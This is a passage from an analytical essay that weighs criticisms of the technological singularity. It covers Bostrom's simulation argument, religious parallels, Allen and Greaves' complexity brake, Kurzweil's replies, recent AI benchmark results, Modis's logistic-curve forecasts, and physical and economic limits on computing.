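Stross's third target is an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman if it has enough computing power to run "ancestor simulations", copies of earlier history so detailed that the people in them are conscious. He argues that at least one of these statements is true:

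1. Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom compares the number of simulated people with the number of real ones. Let p be the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman, i the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and n the average number that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all such people who are simulated is p·i·n/(p·i·n + 1). Suppose that one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those wants to run simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then p·i·n is 10, and 10 out of every 11 people are simulated. Bostrom says that if we can't tell which group we are in, we should think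 it about 91% likely that we are simulated.

He thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three statements, so he doesn't conclude that we live in a simulation. The argument also rests on the assumption that a suitable computer program would be conscious, which anyone who doubts that uploading preserves a mind may well deny.

Stross calls the hypothesis that we are simulated "unfalsifiable, at least by the inmates". He thinks it would make a good basis for a high-tech religion, since it offers an afterlife without a god. He has a "sneaking suspicion" that anyone able to simulate their ancestors wouldn't bother with ancestors as primitive as us. He also asks whether simulating a history that contains a genocide would itself be genocide.

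Stross's suspicion amounts to Bostrom's second statement, and the moral question is a reason to believe it. Accepting one of the three options doesn't refute the trilemma. This option also requires a great deal of agreement among civilizations. In the example above, the share of civilizations interested in running simulations would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand before the chance that we are simulated dropped to about 1%. His complaint about falsifiability is stronger, but it applies to the claim that we live in a simulation, which Bostrom's paper doesn't make.

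### Two arguments against Kurzweil's version

Uploaded minds and simulated worlds have little to do with machines that improve machines. Good's intelligence explosion could happen on ordinary chips, in a world that nobody is simulating. The coding agents that laboratories now use to help build their next models are not copies of anyone's brain, so a worldwide ban on uploading would not stop them. An intelligence explosion would also look the same to us whether or not our world is a simulation.

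Uploading could still be one way to start Good's loop. In 2011 a reader suggested to Stross that if computers kept getting faster, uploaded people could think much faster than the rest of us. At a thousand times normal speed, they would live through a year in under nine hours, and some of them might spend it on AI research. Stross answered only that chips were close to their physical limits. If uploading fails, that rules out only this route to superintelligence.

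Brain emulation is unlikely to be the first route to the singularity. Schons became interested in emulation partly because he hoped that brain-like AI would share human values, but he is less sure of that now because AI is developing so quickly. For now, AI is helping emulation instead, since AI programs that trace neurons are a large part of why brain maps have become cheaper.

Kurzweil's version is more vulnerable to this objection because he also promises that people will merge with their machines and escape death. If uploads prove impossible, miserable or illegal, machines might still become a billion times more powerful than we are, but we would not share in that power.

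The simulation argument also has an awkward consequence for the optimist. Someone who is confident that our descendants will run vast numbers of ancestor simulations has little reason to accept either of Bostrom's first two statements, which leaves the third. An optimist who accepts the third must also believe that the future he predicts has probably already happened to someone else.

### Salvation by technology

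Singularitarian thinking most resembles religion on the subject of death. Stross's follow-up to his essay was about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian whom he saw as a source of that thinking. According to Boing Boing's (2011) summary, Fyodorov believed that evolution was leading humanity towards perfection and that mortality was the main sign that we were still far from it. He wanted people to unite against death, make everyone immortal and raise the dead to join them. Because the earth would then be overcrowded, he proposed settling the oceans and space.

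According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Cosmism*, Tolstoy and Dostoevsky admired Fyodorov, but he died a pauper in 1903. His programme resembles Kurzweil's in some detail. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan quotes a newspaper report that Kurzweil intends to live for hundreds of years and resurrect the dead, including his father.

*The Immortalization Commission* (2011), by the British philosopher John Gray, is mostly about Victorian psychical researchers, who looked for scientific proof of an afterlife, and Bolshevik "God-builders", some of whom hoped that science would one day defeat death. Gray groups Kurzweil with them as people who had lost a religion and looked to science for what that religion had promised. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) adds that the immortality on offer resembles Christianity's, in which one's own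 mind and memories survive. In Hinduism and Buddhism, by contrast, the personality dissolves between lives.

Horgan calls the movement a "cult". He debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit in 2008 and treated the subject as a joke. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) no longer finds it funny, because ChatGPT surprised him and because some of the world's richest men, who have influence over the American government, now hold some version of the belief. He recommends *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker argues that an "ideology of technological salvation" lets its followers neglect problems such as climate change by assuming that a superintelligence will solve them.

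*The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, a review in Truthdig, welcomes Becker's book as an exposure of dangerous nonsense. In another review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) is more interested in what the beliefs have done. He compares AI companies with the alchemists who won money from Renaissance emperors by promising gold and eternal life. He also allows that the first breakthroughs in AI might never have happened without such visions. He likens this to Max Weber's theory that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to accumulate the capital for the modern economy.

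Good fits the pattern less well. His argument that an ultraintelligent machine would design a better one does not involve eternal life. His 1965 article opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which sounds like a promise of salvation, but the argument does not rely on that claim.

### What the origin of a belief can show

Some readers replied to Stross's post on Fyodorov that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. In the discussion under *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, one asked whether all geometers had to be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Another thought the Russian roots would matter only if today's believers shared some specific mistake of Fyodorov's. Several called the post guilt by association, and one observed that Stross hadn't drawn a conclusion from the history.

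Fyodorov's own circle illustrates the reply. As a librarian in Moscow, he helped a poor, nearly deaf teenager named Konstantin Tsiolkovsky educate himself. Tsiolkovsky later published the basic equation of rocket flight, in 1903. Fyodorov wanted space travel to make room for the resurrected dead, but rockets work regardless of that religious motive.

The same readers discussed a paper by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, who held that belief in the singularity is fideism, faith that doesn't rest on reason. A commenter answered that most believers think they have evidence and need it, so at worst they are mistaken. That seems right about anyone who offers an argument, including Chalmers, whose premises can be checked whatever he hopes for.

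The charge does weaken the testimony of forecasters who long for a singularity. Suppose a forecaster would announce a singularity within his lifetime with 90% probability if one were coming and, because he longs for it, with 80% probability if it weren't. His announcement should raise a listener's estimate from 10% to only about 11%. If he would make a false announcement only 10% of the time when no singularity was coming, it should raise the estimate to 50%. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, predicts a singularity in 2045, when he would be 97. His confidence is poor evidence for that date, though the date may still be right.

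A strong wish can also affect which facts a person collects. Critics make this complaint about Kurzweil's choice of milestones, and it can be tested by redrawing his charts with someone else's milestones. Skeptics' claims need the same checking. Horgan wrote in 2025 that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer since his debate with Kurzweil in 2008. But in those years, drugs that turn the immune system against tumours gave many patients with advanced melanoma years of life they would not otherwise have had.

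## Is the singularity far off because the mind is poorly understood?

Many of Kurzweil's critics accept that machines may one day outthink people and dispute only his date. After reading Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent machines and uploaded brains might exist in a century but were "not quite so likely as commonly supposed". In a July 2011 Boing Boing essay with the same title, the neuroscientist David Linden respected Kurzweil for making specific predictions but rejected his timetables. Nathan Pensky apparently made the same claim in a 2014 PandoDaily article, "Ray Kurzweil is wrong: The Singularity is not near", whose text could not be consulted.

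Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, made this case briefly in a January 2012 *Scientific American* column, "In the Year 9595". IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, and Shermer asked its chief developer whether Watson knew that it had won. The developer said yes, because he had told it. Shermer thought this was a long way from feeling triumphant. He also wrote that he grows suspicious whenever a prophet expects the biggest event in human history within his own lifetime. The suspicion is reasonable, but the point about triumph has little bearing on Good's argument, which doesn't require a conscious machine.

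In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (2011), a reply to Linden, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon says Linden doubted the dates because he thought our understanding of the brain grows linearly, by about the same amount each year. Three months later, two other authors explained why this understanding might grow so slowly even as the tools of brain science improved.

### The complexity brake

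In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*MIT Technology Review*, 12 October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves granted that a singularity might one day occur but thought it would be "a very long time coming". The steps below follow the outline in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI.

1. Human-level AI needs smarter software as well as faster hardware, because today's programs would not become more intelligent just by running faster.
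2. Engineers could get that software by working from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by duplicating brains, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Engineers are unlikely to duplicate a brain by then, because a good scan doesn't show how the parts behave.
5. They are also unlikely to create an equivalent from scratch, because AI research is far from doing so and is not speeding up enough.
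6. Human-level AI, and with it the singularity, is therefore unlikely by 2045.

The third premise rests on two observations about science. The first is that breakthroughs come irregularly. Neuroscientists did not expect to find that connections between neurons strengthen with use, or that an adult brain can reorganize itself, and they could not have used a trend line to predict when they would. The second is what Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it, and their theories grow more complicated. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more."

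Linden's linear progress and Kurzweil's exponentially improving tools could both be right if the brain gets harder to understand as fast as the tools improve. Suppose each step in understanding it takes twice as much work as the last, and every ten years better tools double the amount of work scientists can do. Scientists would then keep completing one step per decade. But if every step took the same amount of work, the same tools would bring exponential progress, and Allen and Greaves offer no measurement that would distinguish the two cases.

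AI Impacts similarly objects to the whole argument that there is far to go and progress is slow. Without numbers for both the distance and the speed, the argument doesn't show that the singularity won't happen by a particular date. AI Impacts also notes that people with at least as much expertise as Allen and Greaves disagreed with them about how fast progress is.

The fourth premise has held up much better. Cannon replied the day after the article appeared, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanners let people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument with a comparison to birds, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also used. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, and a brain's wiring diagram has the same limitation. Researchers have had a wiring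 diagram for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

The fifth premise received the least support, although it is the one engineers were about to test. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. Allen and Greaves had complained that AI programs were brittle, good at one task but unable to do others. Medical software might contain a great deal of information about the body, yet be unable to infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. The commenter suspected that once AI could make inferences like this, "Strong AI is likely not to be far off."

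Current chatbots make that inference easily. The example has been online since 2011, so they could have learned it from their training text, but they can also handle new examples of the same kind. People still dispute whether the second half of the commenter's prediction was right.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine a week later with *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen had borrowed the title of *The Singularity Is Near* but apparently had not read the book. He said he had written it to answer such objections, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) prints long extracts from both articles.

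Allen and Greaves argued that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and may stop holding. Kurzweil replied by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He thinks technology as a whole does too, even though each project is uncertain.

The comparison between research projects and molecules in a gas assumes that the uncertainties are mostly independent, so that they cancel out. That is nearly true for the molecules but often not for research projects, because one unsolved problem can hold up a whole field. If every route to human-level AI had required a theory of cognition, a thousand laboratories without one would all have failed.

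Kurzweil also said that Allen had confused one technology with the longer trend. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then the pressure to find a replacement grew. This is a fair answer about hardware, but Allen and Greaves's first premise was that hardware isn't enough.

President Obama's science advisers cited better evidence about software in a 2010 report. A large planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Software can improve faster than hardware, at least when the problem is as well defined as this one.

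Kurzweil's most original reply is that the brain can't be the mass of individually shaped circuits that Allen and Greaves described, because the genome is too small to describe them all. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, which comes to 750 million bytes. Listing just the neuron at the far end of each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take around 450 trillion bytes. Genes must therefore supply rules for growing a brain, with a great deal of repetition, and Kurzweil puts the real design information at only tens of millions of bytes. He concedes that experience adds much more, but AI systems can learn from experience too.

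The arithmetic is sound, but a short set of instructions can still be hard to understand. The genome works only inside a living cell, and nobody can read it and deduce how a brain stores a memory. Kurzweil's example of repetition is also weaker than it looks. He points to the billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* warns against confusing the cerebellum's complexity with that of the cerebrum, which does most of what we call thinking. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so a brain could be very repetitive on average and still have a complicated cerebrum.

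Finally, Kurzweil said he wanted to learn enough about the brain's working parts to borrow methods for AI, not to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He added in passing that much of AI had already progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, a point on which he could have based his whole reply.

### Building without a theory

In autumn 2012, a year after the article, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual contest to recognize objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per picture. Their network missed about 15% of the time and the runner-up about 26%. The win persuaded most of the field to take up deep learning, the training of large networks with many layers.

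The neural network behind an LLM is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers set the weights at random and give the network a passage of text with the next word hidden. They compare its prediction with the real word, work out which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and make all those changes at once. They repeat this on trillions of words. The engineers write this learning procedure, but they don't write down what the network learns.

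Allen and Greaves assumed that people must understand intelligence before they can write software that has it. Training avoids this requirement because the complicated part of the software is in the weights, which training finds by trial and correction. Nobody can yet interpret most of them. Researchers study a finished network much as neuroscientists study a brain, and they may well run into a complexity brake of their own, but the network already works. Similarly, Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines.

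Kurzweil's point about the genome fits this history better than it fit the brain science of 2011. The program that trains a large network is tiny compared with the trained network, as the genome is compared with a brain's wiring, and in both cases most of the detail comes from experience.

AI took some ideas from the study of brains. Artificial neurons are a crude copy of real ones, and networks that recognize images draw partly on experiments on the visual system of cats. But these ideas fall far short of the understanding of "every facet of the human brain" that Allen and Greaves thought Kurzweil's schedule required.

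### Two tests of the fifth premise

Results on two benchmarks (standard tests) from the past fifteen months are hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers starting from scratch can make no progress without a theory of cognition. If that were true, their systems should have stalled on tasks that require reasoning about something new.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designs puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A system scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people, so a program that wins only after many wasted moves scores very low. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation,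 2026). The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic's model of that name had reached 30.16% by 24 July.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. Astra scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Only the 62.7% is comparable with other companies' results. The difference shows how much a model's apparent intelligence can depend on the software around it, but that software is also ordinary engineering and didn't come from a theory of the brain.

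FrontierMath Tier 4 is the research-level part of the mathematics test that Jack Clark cited. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, then declared the set saturated, meaning that it was so easy that it could no longer distinguish the best models.

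These two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error can make a correct answer count as wrong, so the early score was probably a little too low. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would have meant about 9% on the remaining problems.

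Together, the two results badly damage the fifth premise, because progress from scratch was fast on tests built to resist memorized answers. Allen and Greaves could reply that they wrote about human-level AI, and that a high score in games and mathematics falls short of it. The ARC Prize Foundation would partly agree, since it says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

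### What high scores leave out

A benchmark can misstate a model's ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The first fault inflates scores and the second lowers them, so an old score on that test is weak evidence of general programming skill.

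Success is also easier to check on benchmarks than in most work. Each ARC-AGI-3 game can be won, and each FrontierMath problem has an answer that a computer can check. A manager deciding whether a project is worth starting, or a doctor whose patient is leaving something out, has no such check and may not learn for years whether they made the right decision.

Mathematics is the field where AI has gone furthest beyond set problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If the verified results are also interesting, the complaint that these systems only pass exams will no longer apply to mathematics,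 though it could still apply to fields that have nothing as strict as Lean.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on cases that differ enough from their training examples. He wants to combine them with explicit rules and models of how the world works. He has not changed his mind about the newest systems, and Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he disputed in September that Astra is AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest form of his view, since the games were new to the models and had no instructions. His complaint about reliability is harder to settle with a benchmark. A system that is right 98% of the time gets an excellent score, but it will finish a fifty-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time.

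Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks a machine must learn how the physical world behaves to reach human intelligence, and that text contains too little information about that. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

LeCun has supported this view by estimating how much data a child takes in through the eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, which gives a total of about 115 trillion bytes. That is about as much as the largest LLMs read in training, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. The comparison is hard to interpret, because most of what the eyes send is repetition, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and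 children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason. In any case, a shortage of visual data would not delay engineers for long, because they can train networks on video.

Comparing words alone supports LeCun better. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Llama 3, an LLM that Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is over 100,000 times as much language. Brains evidently have some way of learning from few examples that LLMs lack. Understanding the brain better might help here, and the complexity brake, if it is real, would delay that understanding.

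Neither critic, though, claims that progress must wait until neuroscience is finished. Marcus would take ideas from the study of human thinking, and LeCun expects engineers to build machines that learn from the world as well as from text. Either may be right that something important is missing, but people who don't know what is missing are in a poor position to say how long it will take to find. A laboratory might find it next year or still be looking in fifty years. In 2011 Allen and Greaves concluded that human-level AI was far away, even though they didn't know what it would require.

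## Does technological growth level off before it runs away?

Other skeptics expect technology to slow down before it reaches anything like a singularity, however engineers arrive at intelligent machines, because everything else that grows eventually slows down. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has argued this for more than twenty years. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from a law that biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. While there is plenty of grass, more rabbits means faster growth. As the grass runs short, growth slows, and the population settles at the number the field can feed. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still possible, which produces a logistic curve.

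The adoption of new products also follows a logistic curve, because each buyer persuades others until few people are left to persuade. Modis concludes that growth under competition never stays exponential, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the early parts of logistic curves for exponentials.

The method has had successes. In the late 1980s, forecasts of AIDS deaths in the United States ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. Modis fitted a logistic curve to the figures up to 1988 and forecast that AIDS would cause at most 2.3% of all deaths. The share leveled off near that figure by 1995, then fell as better drugs arrived.

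But the law only describes growth towards a fixed limit, and the limit can change. If the farmer moves the fence, the rabbits start multiplying again. One of Modis's own examples shows this. He fitted a logistic to the total oil the United States had produced, and it matched the data well. Annual output fell for most of the period between 1970 and 2008, as one would expect from the curve. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2019 output had more than doubled.

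Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but expects a steeper successor to take over, so that the "cascade of S-curves" is exponential as a whole (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Modis answers that the small S-curves are steps in a larger one, which levels off too. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves, and Italy built its railways in three. Those waves had to stop because there is a limited number of stable elements and a limited amount of land in Italy, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for technology as a whole. Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth must end some day, but he thinks it will end after the singularity. He and Modis therefore disagree mainly about how far technology can grow before it levels off.

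### How late the bend shows

Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve and has reached a fraction p of its ceiling. An exponential curve that matched its earliest growth will be at 1/(1 − p) times the technology's actual level, an overshoot of p/(1 − p) relative to that level.

| Level reached, as a share of the ceiling | Growth still to come | Overshoot of the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 1% |
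| 10% | 10-fold | 11% |
| 25% | 4-fold | 33% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 100% |

Modis thinks most people would notice the difference once an exponential overshoots the S-curve by 15%, which happens at about 13% of the ceiling. In practice, noticing it often takes longer because forecasters don't know the true early growth rate. They estimate it from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can hide the start of the bend. In the American oil figures, the exponential and the S-curve fitted about equally well until 1951, when production had reached about 20% of its supposed ceiling.

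Extrapolating from past growth can badly mislead an optimist. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on coal in 1904, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams believed that world coal output had doubled every ten years since 1840. At that rate, it would have grown several thousandfold since 1900, but it has grown about twelvefold.

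The same arithmetic is an equal problem for the skeptic. If a trend departs from an exponential by less than 10%, its ceiling must be at least 11 times the present level, but it could also be a billion times the present level, and the data so far would look the same.

Modis argues that a technology can't seriously affect society until it has passed about a tenth of its ceiling, much as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's final height may still be eaten by rabbits. If Kurzweil's trends already affect society seriously but still look exponential, they must be at roughly 7% to 13% of their ceilings and could still grow by a factor of 7 to 14.

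That rule doesn't hold for chips. IBM's first personal computer was already changing offices with a processor that had 29,000 transistors, and some laptop processors now have about three million times as many.

Growth has passed most of the limits he predicted. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors in a microprocessor to increase at most eightfold. Intel's new Poulson chip had 3.1 billion, which put the limit at about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max reached 92 billion in 2023. He thought internet use had peaked at 72% of Americans and would soon stop at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union, at least until a new wave of growth began. About three-quarters of the world's population is now online. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it averaged about 2.4% a year from then until 2024, up from 1.8% over the previous twelve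 years.

### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's case for acceleration covers much more than computer chips. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a factor of ten. The events fall close to a straight line, so the gaps between them shrink roughly in proportion to how long ago they happened.

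The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early evolutionary events on Kurzweil's chart were arbitrary choices. Several, such as the first primates, matter mainly because they led to humans, and a history of beetle evolution would have different milestones. Kurzweil replied with a second chart based on 15 lists from other sources, and the events again fell near a straight line.

Modis collected those lists, and he is frank about their faults. Only twelve of the fifteen were independent. He filled in the dates on one list himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for his class. Twelve independent lists are still a fair answer to the charge that Kurzweil invented the pattern, but they can't correct a bias that all the compilers share, which is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. When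 someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would even know what the internet was.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the chart's axes. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he wrote for The Technium in 2006 and reposted twenty years later, he argues that a chart of this kind always puts the singularity in the present. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening at that moment. Kelly thinks someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have found a singularity in 1800.

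He is only partly right. Suppose that milestones really occurred in 1000, 1500, 1750, 1875 and so on, with each gap half as long as the one before. They would form a straight line on a chart drawn in 2000. Someone who used the same list in 1750 would find gaps of 500 and 250 years, with no sign that they were about to shrink to zero. To make the line point to 1750, he would have to add recent events that later compilers left out. People do tend to add such events, so we can't tell from the chart whether change is really accelerating or people have just forgotten more of the older events.

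Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter criticized Kurzweil for seeing a "knee" in his exponential curves. The position of the apparent knee depends on the graph's vertical scale.

Critics can confuse the curves too. Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century's progress would have taken only 20 years at the pace of 2000. He expected the same amount of progress again in 14 years, and then again in seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to a book, keeps halving the time and finds that the fifteenth repetition takes about eight hours, which it calls absurd. But endless halving describes a hyperbola, whereas Kurzweil assumes that the pace doubles every ten years. On that assumption, the successive periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth lasts eleven months. The forecast is still startling, but the pace never becomes infinite.

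Some researchers do fit a hyperbola to the milestones. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* finds one that reaches infinity around 2027, and compares it with a formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960. That formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. It was still close in 1990, but for 2000 it gave 6.9 billion people when there were 6.1 billion. For early October 2026 it gives 1.7 trillion, about two hundred times the real number.

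World population is the best historical example of growth that looked explosive and then levelled off. Korotayev accordingly interprets the date in the milestone series as an inflection point, after which global evolution slows down. But population growth slowed mainly because people chose to have smaller families, and nothing in the earlier figures showed that they would. The example therefore doesn't show whether something similar will slow the growth of machine intelligence.

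### Counting inventions and milestones

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure the rate of innovation. He took more than 7,000 important developments from a history of science and technology, divided the number in each period by the world's population, and found that the rate had peaked in 1873. American patents per person peaked around 1915. He concluded that innovation was slowing towards a limit.

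Kurzweil's claim is about how fast technology changes, not about inventions per person. If the population doubles and the number of inventions grows by half, inventions per person fall by a quarter, even though technology is changing faster than before. Histories also tend to give a whole field, such as software, only a few entries, however much happens in it.

The US patent rate has also passed its 1915 peak. The United States granted about 43 patents per 100,000 residents that year, and in 2019 it granted about 51 per 100,000 to US residents alone. This doesn't prove that Americans have become more inventive, because companies now patent smaller improvements and the law covers more kinds of invention. But patent rates depend too much on law and business habits to establish a decline.

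Modis proposed testing the singularity by checking when new milestones appear. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so one followed by a shorter gap must have brought more change. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) compares an exponential and a logistic fitted to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. The exponential put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic put the next two in 2033 and 2078. He reports that no milestone had appeared, and counts this against the singularity. In another version of the check, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he lists only three missing milestones, for 2008, 2015 and 2018.

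Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. His original list dates the internet to 1995, so the gap was 28 years. The exponential model had predicted 14 years and the logistic model 38. The logistic model was closer, but AI arrived ten years earlier than it predicted, and the gap was shorter than the previous one, the 45 years before the internet.

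Modis's choice of milestones is as much of a problem as his result. He decides what counts as a milestone in a test of his own forecast, and another judge might have added the smartphone or gene editing. His new data also include 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. The peak has also moved, from the 1990s in the original study to between the internet and AI in the new fit. Kelly's complaint that the singularity is always near has so far applied to Modis's turning point too.

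### What could stop computing

Physics and engineering give better reasons than growth curves do to expect a ceiling, because they identify what will run out. Heat has already ended the rapid rise in chip speeds. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 100 million cycles a second in 1994 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Beyond that they became too hot, and twenty years later the fastest ran at only about 6 billion. Computing power kept growing because manufacturers put more processors side by side on each chip. This suits neural networks, whose calculations are easy to divide among many processors, so in this case one S-curve followed another, as Kurzweil predicted.

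Chipmakers can't shrink transistors forever, since the narrowest parts are already only a few dozen atoms wide. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that conventional chips could become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach that limit in about 15 years, well before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. At one two-hundredth of the limit, efficiency would differ from an exponential trend by only half a percent, so nobody could find the limit by studying the trend. The estimate doesn't apply to chips that work on different principles, but nobody has yet shown that those can replace conventional ones.

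Electricity may become scarce sooner. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the biggest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch has estimated that the power needed for the largest training runs doubles about every year. If Colossus 2's power demand doubled nine times, it would need roughly as much electricity as the whole United States uses now.

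Money sets a similar limit. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to invest 77% more than in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate for seven more years, it would exceed the current annual output of the American economy. Spending growth must therefore slow within about a decade unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

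These limits apply to inputs such as chips and power, but better algorithms can get more out of the same inputs. A limit can also come too late to matter. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* points out that a nuclear chain reaction stops when it has used up its uranium or blown it apart, but this limit doesn't prevent the explosion.

### Do the current AI curves bend?

Growth in the inputs to AI development shows no clear slowdown yet. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Figures for newer models are rougher because companies rarely publish them. Epoch thought that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. Yet GPT-5 was more capable, so AI can improve even when one input falls. The electrical power used by the largest data centers is still rising steeply, with Colossus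 2 drawing about six times as much as the first Colossus did in 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure of AI ability, combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, so the index shows no slowdown.

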